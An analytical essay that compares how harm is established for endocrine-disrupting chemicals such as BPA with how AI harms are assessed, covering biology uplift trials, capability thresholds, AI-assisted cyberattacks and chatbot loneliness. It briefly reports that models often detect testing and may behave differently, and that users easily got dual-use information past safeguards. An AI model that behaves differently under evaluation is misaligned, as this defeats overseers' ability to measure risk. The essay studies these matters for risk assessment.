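| Daily dose (micrograms per kg) | Animals with an abnormality, out of 100 | Part of the standard test? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 15 | No |
| 10 | 22 | No |
| 100 | 11 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 27 | Yes |

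In the standard test, toxicologists would see nothing unusual at 100 or 1,000 micrograms and clear harm at 10,000. They would take 1,000 as the highest dose without harm, divide it by 100 and declare 10 micrograms safe. Yet at 10 micrograms the abnormality is more than twice as common as in untreated animals.

Hormone systems can produce such curves because cells adjust to the signals they receive. A small dose of an oestrogen-like chemical may switch a process on, while a large dose makes the cell withdraw some of its receptors, which weakens the process again. At the highest doses, ordinary poisoning may become the main effect.

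The Endocrine Society says that these responses are common in EDCs and that animal and cell studies have demonstrated them extensively. It adds that, because of them, there may be no safe level of exposure. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from the shape of the curve, since the effect in the invented example could disappear below 0.1 micrograms.

The Society acknowledges a more awkward consequence, which is that reducing exposure may have uncertain effects on risk. If a rule cut exposure from 100 micrograms to 10 in the example, more animals would be harmed. The Society treats this as a reason for hazard-based regulation, and removing a chemical with such a curve altogether would indeed be safer than using somewhat less of it.

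Sceptics have good reason to be careful with individual results of this kind. With 20 animals in each group instead of 100, researchers would expect two abnormal animals among the controls and about four at 10 micrograms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In groups this small, a chance excess at one low dose can also look like a non-monotonic response. To tell the two apart, researchers need to use larger groups or repeat the experiment after naming the suspicious dose in advance.

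### The CLARITY-BPA experiment

By 2011 researchers had published more than 5,000 safety-related studies on BPA without settling the dispute. In *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, the advisory committee of the German Society of Toxicology argued that later studies with more animals, or with hypotheses fixed in advance, had failed to confirm positive results from some exploratory studies. A few studies that followed official guidelines supported the safety of current exposure, while hundreds of academic studies gave evidence against it.

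The US government tried to resolve this by having both kinds of scientist work on the same experiment. NIEHS, the National Toxicology Program and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up CLARITY-BPA in 2010. An FDA laboratory ran the core study, a two-year rat experiment that followed official guidelines. Fourteen university teams examined tissues and animals from the same programme for subtler changes, for example in the brain and prostate.

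*Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) describes the design of the core study. Researchers put BPA into the stomachs of pregnant rats from the sixth day of gestation until labour. They dosed the pups directly from the day after birth, because little BPA passes through the mothers' milk in these rats (*NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*). Some pups received BPA only until they were three weeks old and others received it for life, so that the researchers could see whether early exposure was enough to cause harm. They examined some of the rats after one year and the rest after two.

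The researchers gave rats BPA at five doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day. A control group received none. Two more groups received ethinyl estradiol, the oestrogen in most contraceptive pills, so the researchers could check whether the rats responded to an oestrogen at all.

At the highest dose of BPA, the government scientists found changes in the ovary, uterus and vagina, and in the pituitary gland of males, that "may be treatment-related". Some groups given lower doses also differed from the controls. The scientists did not attribute these differences to BPA because the differences did not increase with dose, sometimes appeared in only one low or intermediate group, and formed no consistent pattern across organs, ages or the two dosing schedules.

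The first reason is valid only if the response to BPA is monotonic. A non-monotonic effect would look like the results the scientists set aside, with an excess at one low dose and nothing at the next. Their second reason is better because it does not depend on the shape of the curve. They made many comparisons, using statistical tests they call "low-stringency". At the usual significance level of 5 per cent, 500 comparisons would produce about 25 false positives even if BPA had no effect.

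Ethinyl estradiol at the higher dose had several clear effects on the female rats, which supports the core study. But that dose, 0.5 micrograms per kilogram, is about what a woman gets from a contraceptive pill. The result shows that the test can detect a full medical dose of a potent oestrogen, but it is less useful for judging whether the test can detect a weak oestrogen.

Academic scientists read the results quite differently. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* defends EFSA's position and reports that the lowest dose affected the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart. The effects came from both the core study and the university laboratories, which received their tissues without being told how each rat had been treated. This protects against biased reading of the slides, but not against chance. Chance findings should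 be spread about evenly across the five doses, so a count of the effects at each dose would be more informative than a list of organs.

The university results were also mixed. *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A* describes one team that thought BPA could raise the risk of prostate cancer in old age and another that found no significant change in the make-up of immune cells.

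Badding and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Exponent and the plastics manufacturer Covestro, go further than the government scientists and argue that even the highest dose did no harm. Their treatment of the ovaries shows how much judgement this conclusion takes. When dosing was limited to early life, the average ovary weighed 136 milligrams at the highest dose and 157 in the controls. When dosing continued for life, the average was 140 in both. They suspect that the 157 figure was unusually high, which is a fair point because the rats dosed for life had received the same early exposure. They are less convincing about ovarian cysts. They accept that BPA may have contributed to the cysts and that official guidelines allow regulators to count them as adverse, but dismiss them partly because they were no longer more common after two years.

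A regulator who accepts this reading could treat 25,000 micrograms as a harmless dose and set a limit from there. One who accepts the academic reading would have to start below 2.5 micrograms, so the same experiment can support limits more than 10,000 times apart.

### How EFSA arrived at 0.2 nanograms

A tolerable daily intake (TDI) is the daily amount per kilogram of body weight that a regulator judges safe over a lifetime. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary TDI of 4 micrograms for BPA, based on changes in the kidney weight of mice. Its expert panel replaced this in 2023 with a TDI of 0.2 nanograms. A nanogram is a thousandth of a microgram, so the new limit is 20,000 times lower.

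Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, explain how the panel reached its conclusion. The panel mainly reviewed studies published between 2013 and October 2018, together with the CLARITY results, some of which came out later. For each kind of effect, it judged how likely BPA was to have caused it, on a scale that included "Likely", "As Likely As Not" and "Not Likely".

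The panel did not rate any effect "Likely" based on the human evidence. It rated the links with asthma and allergy, obesity, type 2 diabetes and reduced female fertility "As Likely As Not", and those with impaired brain development and reduced male fertility "Not Likely". EFSA continued the assessment because it did not require proof in people.

The animal evidence was stronger. The panel gave a "Likely" rating to a range of effects on the ovaries, uterus, sperm, anxiety, memory and immune system. It used only effects with at least this rating to calculate a safe dose. The most sensitive effect was a change in the number of Th17 cells in mice. These are white blood cells that help drive inflammation and play a part in autoimmune and lung disease.

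The calculation went roughly as follows:

1. The panel estimated the dose at which the change in Th17 cells reaches a set size, and took a cautious value from the lower end of the range. In mice this was about 530 nanograms per kilogram a day.
2. It multiplied this by 0.0155, because the same dose leaves much more active BPA in human blood than in a mouse's. The result was 8.2 nanograms.
3. It divided by 50. This covered other differences between mice and people (a factor of 2.5), differences among people (10) and an extra factor of 2. The answer, about 0.16, rounds to 0.2 nanograms.

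The panel added the factor of 2 because it thought another effect might occur at a lower dose than the change in Th17 cells did. It put the probability of this at 57 to 73 per cent.

Part of the reduction since 2015 comes from a revised estimate of human exposure, independent of any effect on the immune system. The two studies of volunteers indicated that a dose of BPA leads to about four times as much exposure in human blood as EFSA's earlier model had assumed. This alone would have lowered a limit based on mice by about a factor of four.

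EFSA then compared the new limit with its estimates of how much BPA people eat. Average intake in every age group was a hundred to a thousand times the limit, and Lambré and colleagues concluded that BPA in food was a health concern. This finding led the EU to ban BPA in materials that touch food. In 2015 EFSA had used the same intake estimates and found no health concern from diet, so the change in its conclusion was due entirely to the new limit.

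The Endocrine Society writes that EFSA set the limit "drawing on the results of the CLARITY-BPA study". Lambré and colleagues call that study important, but the limit of 0.2 nanograms comes from an effect in mice, and CLARITY used rats.

### Why other agencies disagreed

Two other public bodies rejected the new limit: Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which had hosted the 2016 Berlin meeting, and the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union. Both doubted that a rise in Th17 cells in mice is harmful in itself, or that anyone had shown it to cause disease in people. Toxicologists have long made the same objection, that a change in the body is not necessarily an injury.

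The objection is serious, because the panel based its limit on a cell count and had no human study of BPA and immune disease that it rated "Likely". But in animals it had also rated allergic lung inflammation "Likely", which is much closer to a recognizable disease than a cell count is. The panel thought it more likely than not that some other effect would occur at an even lower dose, so it did not expect the limit to depend on Th17 cells alone.

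The BfR based its own TDI on sperm damage in rodents and set it at 200 nanograms per kilogram a day, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. EFSA estimates that people typically take in about 20 to 200 nanograms per kilogram a day. Most people would therefore be within the German limit but far above EFSA's.

The European Medicines Agency also argued that BPA had not affected Th17 cells in CLARITY. Defenders of EFSA reply that none of the CLARITY laboratories measured these cells, in which case the argument fails. The university team found no significant change in the make-up of immune cells, which gives the agency some support, but a general count of immune cells could miss a change in one small group.

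EFSA's defenders also overreach when they write that the low-dose effects in CLARITY "fully support" the 20,000-fold reduction. By EFSA's own conversion factor for rats, the lowest dose in CLARITY corresponds to about 400 nanograms in people. Dividing this by 50 gives 8 nanograms, which is forty times EFSA's limit of 0.2 nanograms. Regulators usually divide further when even the lowest dose has an effect, which might bring the figure down to about 1 nanogram. The academic reading of CLARITY therefore supports a very large reduction, but not one as large as EFSA's.

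The American limit is even further from EFSA's. It is almost certainly 50 micrograms, which is 250,000 times EFSA's 0.2 nanograms. The Endocrine Society gives it as 50 nanograms, which understates the gap a thousandfold. The German food safety commission's factor of 250,000 exactly matches the ratio using micrograms. North American regulators also regard intakes of up to 0.5 micrograms as no significant risk, which would make no sense if the limit were a tenth of that.

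The German commission attributes much of the divergence to the difficulty of choosing adequate studies as a starting point. In the BPA case, for example, EFSA and the BfR had access to the same mouse data on Th17 cells but disagreed about whether those data should count.

### The UNEP-WHO report of 2026

On 17 November 2026 UNEP and WHO published *State of the Science of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals 2026*, their first major update since the 2012 assessment that James Lamb's group criticized. The new report covers EDCs as a class. WHO said in its announcement, *Evidence mounts that exposure to hormone-disrupting chemicals starts before birth* (2026), that more than a decade of research had "strengthened and broadened" the evidence of harm to people and wildlife.

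The paper considers both statistical associations between exposure and disease and the mechanisms by which a chemical could cause it. Combining them makes sense when experiments on people are impossible, because a known mechanism makes an association less likely to be a coincidence. It rates the evidence as strongest for effects on brain development and behaviour and for reproductive problems, including falling sperm counts. It reports growing confidence in links with type 2 diabetes and asthma. It describes the link with cardiovascular disease as still "emerging", although Bega lists cardiovascular health among the areas where evidence has become stronger since 2012. Fatty liver disease and possible effects on the kidneys are newer concerns.

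The UNEP-WHO rating for brain development and EFSA's can both be right, although EFSA called a link with BPA "Not Likely" on the human evidence. EFSA assessed one chemical, mostly on studies up to 2018, while the UNEP-WHO rating covers a large class that includes chemicals with much better evidence against them. A regulator therefore can't treat a strong rating for the class as a rating for BPA.

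The report's weakest argument is that some diseases have become more common so quickly that the rise is "unlikely to be explained primarily by genetic change". That is true, but diet, exercise and diagnosis can also change within a generation, so EDCs are only one of several possible explanations.

Laura Vandenberg, one of the lead authors, told the Associated Press that there was now "essentially a statement of irrefutable evidence" linking EDCs to effects on human health. AsiaOne's *Latest science shows chemicals in many everyday items pose a growing threat* (2026), which carried the story, reports her saying that there was already a lot of evidence in 2012, but that it did not necessarily point to the same kinds of effect. More consistent results are an advance, but "irrefutable" is too strong for links that the report calls emerging.

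The report is not independent of the older dispute. The Endocrine Society (2026) announced that four of its experts were lead section authors, and Vandenberg had also contributed to the 2012 edition. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the report is not a neutral verdict on the Society's position.

The chemical industry's first response was mild. The International Council of Chemical Associations asked for "science-based" regulation that lets society keep the benefits of modern products. Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council said the best way to regulate additives in plastics is through laws that determine a chemical's risk by evaluating its uses. Both were arguing about how to regulate, and neither disputed a particular finding.

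Frederic Leusch, an environmental toxicologist at Griffith University in Australia who did not work on the report, called the level of exposure that triggers a given effect the "proverbial million-dollar question." Åke Bergman, who worked on the two earlier editions, said that there is no known safe level for most EDCs. This can mean either that no safe level exists or that nobody has found one, and researchers often can't tell which, for the same reasons that EFSA and the BfR disagree. Leusch still thinks the hazard is worrying enough to justify reducing exposure now.

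## Judging whether an AI capability causes harm

Researchers can give an AI model to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare what the two groups manage to do, an experiment no ethics committee would allow with BPA. They have little time to do it because developers replace their models within months. Their findings so far differ a lot between biological weapons, cyberattacks and the slower harm a chatbot may do to its user.

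### Hazard, exposure and causation for an AI model

A capability evaluation gives evidence of hazard. Evaluators might ask a model to find the mistake in a failed virology experiment or to break into a practice network, and compare its score with an expert's. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that early in 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such help could be useful to somebody trying to grow a dangerous virus. But the score does not measure risk, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and evaluators have little guidance on how to combine such scores with the other factors that determine it.

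A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score, because a model that fails to solve a problem might succeed with more attempts, more computing time or better tools, and later users may have all of these. Similarly, a rat study that finds no effect doesn't prove that the chemical is harmless.

Exposure depends on who can use the model and on the safeguards around it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells one of them in two versions. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The two versions therefore present the same hazard but different exposure, like the cooked and the raw egg.

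A developer can also change exposure quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent in August 2026, because the safeguards had stopped too many harmless ones. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Any added danger depends on which requests Anthropic let through, so it need not be proportional to the cut in blocks. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model can't adjust exposure after release.

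The comparison with chemicals is less exact when the person harmed by a model is not the person using it. BPA harms the people who take it in, so researchers can estimate exposure from urine samples. When someone uses a model to plan an attack, the victims may never have used it, so the number of users is a poor guide to exposure. A million students asking about viruses may add nothing to the danger, whereas one well-equipped group with bad intentions could add a great deal. The comparison fits better for a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening, because any harm falls on the user.

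To show that a model makes a difference, researchers need evidence of uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the means they already had. The best evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model. Such a trial can show that access caused people to do better at the task they were set, but not whether anyone would attempt the harmful act in real life.

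Incident records show what people have actually done with AI, but usually not whether they would have succeeded without it. Ziosi and colleagues add that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may capture the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or most severe ones.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory took place near Boston between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their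 devices.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus that made cells glow green. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without safeguards.

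Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main outcome would be completing all three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

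This does not prove that the models gave no help. With only nine successes in total, the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to raising it 2.6 times. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Even if the models had tripled the odds, about one trial in four would have missed the effect.

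Some of the secondary results point towards a modest benefit:

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, everyone included | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The cell-growing result for all participants just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the result for regular attenders passes it. The result for regular attenders is less reliable than it looks because it leaves out 25 people who had already been randomly assigned to groups, although about equal numbers dropped out of each group. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days earlier than those without it.

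Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people completed the step with AI than without it in 21 cases. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four.

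Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation, a subject also disputed in toxicology. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which could hide a real benefit. Differences in diet can similarly hide or mimic the effect of a chemical. The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this weakness, because participants were randomly assigned to them.

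The trial's results surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people. This estimate is a judgement, but it is one of the few attempts to connect laboratory performance to real-world harm. The 2025 trial makes an average fivefold uplift unlikely for the models and novices it tested.

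Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because participants were given equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the separate steps into one project. But an attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks and might be much better at getting help from a model. Two in five people in the AI group, for example, never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine.

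### Why novices did better at a computer than at a bench

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used models of the same generation and found a large effect. The researchers gave people without biology training eight sets of difficult problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with AI scored higher than the experts.

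The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, while the novices had ample time. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternately with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did the longer tasks. These samples are small, but the fourfold difference is too large to dismiss as chance.

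The two studies don't contradict each other. Choosing the correct statements about an experiment mostly takes knowledge, which a model can supply directly. To keep cells alive, a novice has to handle them without contaminating them and recognize by eye when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

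The models' own mistakes also mattered. In the DNA task they often gave the wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice has little chance of noticing. Better models could remove this obstacle without improving a novice's lab skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that newer AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps by themselves, can already run some biological design work from start to finish. It adds that agents may let experts test many more designs, which a trial with novices can't assess.

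Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, although the models had safeguards. Developers have since added stronger safeguards, but the result shows why a safeguard is weak evidence of low exposure until someone has tried to get round it.

### What developers found in newer models

For models released in 2026, the main evidence about what they can do in biology comes from their developers. The developers publish it in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with existing weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones.

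A model could cross the CB-1 threshold by guiding people through known methods, whereas CB-2 depends on whether it can replace scarce experts in original research. Anthropic put Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model below CB-2 can still be a serious hazard.

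Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the model the same classification in September. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the similar Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and those weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic writes that it will "treat" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a decision about safeguards and does not show that anyone could make a weapon with the model.

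*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November, with teams that included experts. In one scenario the teams worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and in another on rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were.

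These figures suggest a large gain in speed and a much smaller one in the quality of the plans. But they are estimates by graders and participants, which are weaker evidence than a measured comparison with teams that lacked the model. The Boston trial gives a reason for caution about such estimates, because over the weeks participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it helped less.

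Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI releases, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. This doubt is hard to answer, because the current verdict is based on the ways models still fail, and someone may work around those failures after testing ends.

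Incident records also show that some people are trying to get this help. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. This matters for exposure because it suggests that some of the people seeking help have training and resources, unlike the novices in the trials. It is not evidence of uplift, since a trained scientist may have learned little from the model. Despite the article's title, potentially dangerous research is also not always an attempt to build a weapon.

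### Cyberattacks that are faster but not new

The evidence that AI contributes to harm is much stronger for cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

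Researchers who study EDCs cannot tell by examining a patient with diabetes whether BPA caused the disease, but investigators of a cyberattack may have records of the attacker's commands and messages to a model. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to write malicious software and 6.5 per cent had used it to move further into a network they had already entered. In one case, a state-sponsored group connected Anthropic's programming tool to other software to build a largely automatic attack platform.

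Such records establish that people use AI in attacks. It is harder to say how much additional damage results, because many of these attackers could have written the software themselves or bought it. The NCSC's description provides part of the answer, since if AI makes attacks cheaper and quicker, the same people can attack more targets, even with familiar kinds of attack. Some of the recorded rise might still come from closer monitoring or from causes unrelated to AI, and there are no randomized trials to rule this out.

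The 832 accounts also can't show how common misuse is, because they include only people whom Anthropic noticed. As Mishcon de Reya points out, more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The firm takes a fall of 8.6 per cent in the use of AI for deceptive emails as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious work, but they may instead have begun writing those emails with a different model.

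Capability evaluations provide evidence of hazard. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code to exploit a security flaw. Opus 5.5 later matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card, although Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

This last finding is compatible with the rise in attacks, and together they show a weakness in tests that concentrate on novelty. Anyone who looked only for new kinds of attack would have found little to worry about in either the model or the incidents, even though an increase in ordinary attacks can do a great deal of damage to organisations with ordinary defences.

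The NCSC had expected much of this. In an earlier forecast of the threat up to 2027, it said that most groups outside the leading ones would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models, and that capable open models would probably make such tools easier to build. The forecast strengthens the causal case somewhat, because the agency named the mechanism before it saw the rise. It also indicates that exposure no longer depends only on the companies with the most capable models.

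### Loneliness and AI companions

Some people use chatbots as friends or partners, and any resulting harm, such as increased loneliness, would develop slowly. This kind of harm most resembles the diseases that endocrinologists attribute to EDCs. Loneliness is common, has many causes and may take months or years to change, so no single case can show that a chatbot was responsible.

Exposure is easy to establish, because surveys show that many people use AI for company or advice. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Nearly half of the 11- to 25-year-olds surveyed in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans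 Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, 2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

The young people in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the others. A survey can't show why. Talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both.

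National trends don't help much either. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39 per cent in September 2025 to 29 per cent in May 2026, while Australians increasingly used chatbots in personal ways. This doesn't show that chatbots reduce loneliness. Only 15 per cent of Australians said they had shared personal thoughts or feelings with one, so loneliness could fall nationally for other reasons even if chatbots made this group lonelier.

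Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Researchers can use such repeated answers to test whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports signs of both. Lonely people may seek companionship from chatbots, and this may deepen their loneliness over time.

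If chatbot use makes people lonely and loneliness also leads people to use chatbots, a survey that counts lonely chatbot users will exaggerate the harm, because some of them were lonely first. The harm would still be real, and a more worrying possibility is that loneliness and chatbot use could keep increasing each other.

The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) notes that the researchers also tracked major life events. This helps because a divorce, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. But the researchers could not track everything, and people still decided for themselves whether to use a chatbot. The newspaper therefore overstates the evidence when it answers "a pretty clear no" to whether chatbots reduce loneliness. The participants were also adults, so the study is only indirect evidence about the teenagers in the Gallup survey.

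A further Stanford study, which analysed the conversations of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service on which people design characters and talk to them, suggests that the effect may depend on the person. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that people with few social contacts who used the service to make virtual friends had a poor sense of well-being. This could mean that isolated people are more vulnerable, as a fetus is more vulnerable than an adult to some hormones. It could also mean that isolated people tend to be unhappy whether or not they use a chatbot.

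A randomized trial could separate these explanations better than another survey could. Researchers could ask some adults to use a companion chatbot for several months and others to go without one, and stop the trial if participants became distressed. Running the same trial with twelve-year-olds would be harder to justify. Even a good trial with adults might be too short to detect a change that takes years.

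Hazard is the least developed part of the case. Developers test how models respond to vulnerable users, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5's results on user well-being and mental health were broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Evaluators can judge whether a single reply to someone in distress is dangerous, but they have no accepted test for whether many kind and sensible replies gradually replace the company of other people.

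### From test results to use in the world

Chemical regulators use a safety factor to account for differences between animal tests and real life. AI evaluators have no comparable number, partly because a model test can overstate or understate the risk.

Some tests overestimate what users will achieve. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know enough to ask them. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, so the novices were failing to use abilities the models had. The laboratory trial showed a further gap between knowing what to do and doing it.

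Other tests understate the danger. Users may find better ways to prompt a model, and companies may build tools on it that its developer never tested. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in how evaluators word a request can also change the results, and that developers usually test models in isolation, although many harms appear only after other companies build the models into products. Models often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that this happens more than the company believes among the limitations of its own assessment.

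Realistic trials can narrow the gap, but they are slow. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR doesn't consider money the main obstacle, since one leading set of computer-based biology questions cost even more. The larger problem is timing, because developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. They launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial.

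METR argues that trials of this kind may be "first among equals" but should not replace other tests. That seems right for biology. The trial there measured uplift directly, but it tested novices using older models. The developers' newer tests cover experts but rely more on judgement, so neither kind of evidence fully makes up for the other's weakness. Whether a test predicts real use matters less for cyberattacks, because people already use AI to carry them out.

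The grades below rate the quality of the evidence, not the size of the harm. Evidence about biological weapons, for example, can be weak even though the weapons could kill a great many people.

| Harm | Evidence of hazard | Evidence of exposure | Evidence that AI causes the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Strong for knowledge and planning, uncertain for practical work and new weapons | Moderate: developers have caught trained people seeking help, but nobody knows how many others there are | Weak: one inconclusive laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, and estimates of expert uplift from newer ones |
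| Cyberattacks | Strong for familiar kinds of attack, weak for novel ones | Strong: attackers already use both commercial and open models | Moderate to strong: investigators have observed the use and a rise in attacks, but not measured how much AI added |
| Loneliness from AI companions | Weak: a plausible mechanism but no accepted test | Strong: large surveys in many countries | Weak to moderate: a 12-month study suggests an effect in both directions, in adults only |

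## Setting the standard of proof before the evidence arrives

In its 2025 statement, the Endocrine Society wrote that regulators need to establish "a priori" how strong the evidence against a chemical must be before they act. It argued that a rule fixed in advance would avoid long and expensive evaluations and make decisions more consistent and transparent. Fixing the rule early also matters because people look harder for faults in a study when they dislike its conclusion. When EFSA and Germany's BfR argued over whether a change in the immune cells of mice counts as harm, everyone could already see how much the answer would affect the safe dose of BPA.

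The Endocrine Society has not named the level of proof itself. Its closest attempt, a "strong possibility" of an adverse effect, could mean a 30 per cent chance to one official and 80 per cent to another. In 2023 it also asked for the required evidence to be "proportionate to the levels of data available", so that regulators could identify a poorly studied chemical as an endocrine disruptor on less evidence than a well-studied one. This has some merit, because otherwise manufacturers gain by not testing. But anyone setting such a standard in advance would also have to specify how far it falls as the data get thinner.

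### Why research cannot supply the number

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. Scientists who accept one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question at all.

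Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A simple formula shows how it affects the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that a chemical is harmful, *W* the cost of leaving it on the market if it is, and *R* the cost of restricting it if it isn't. A regulator who wants the lower expected cost should restrict the chemical when

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / (*R* + *W*).

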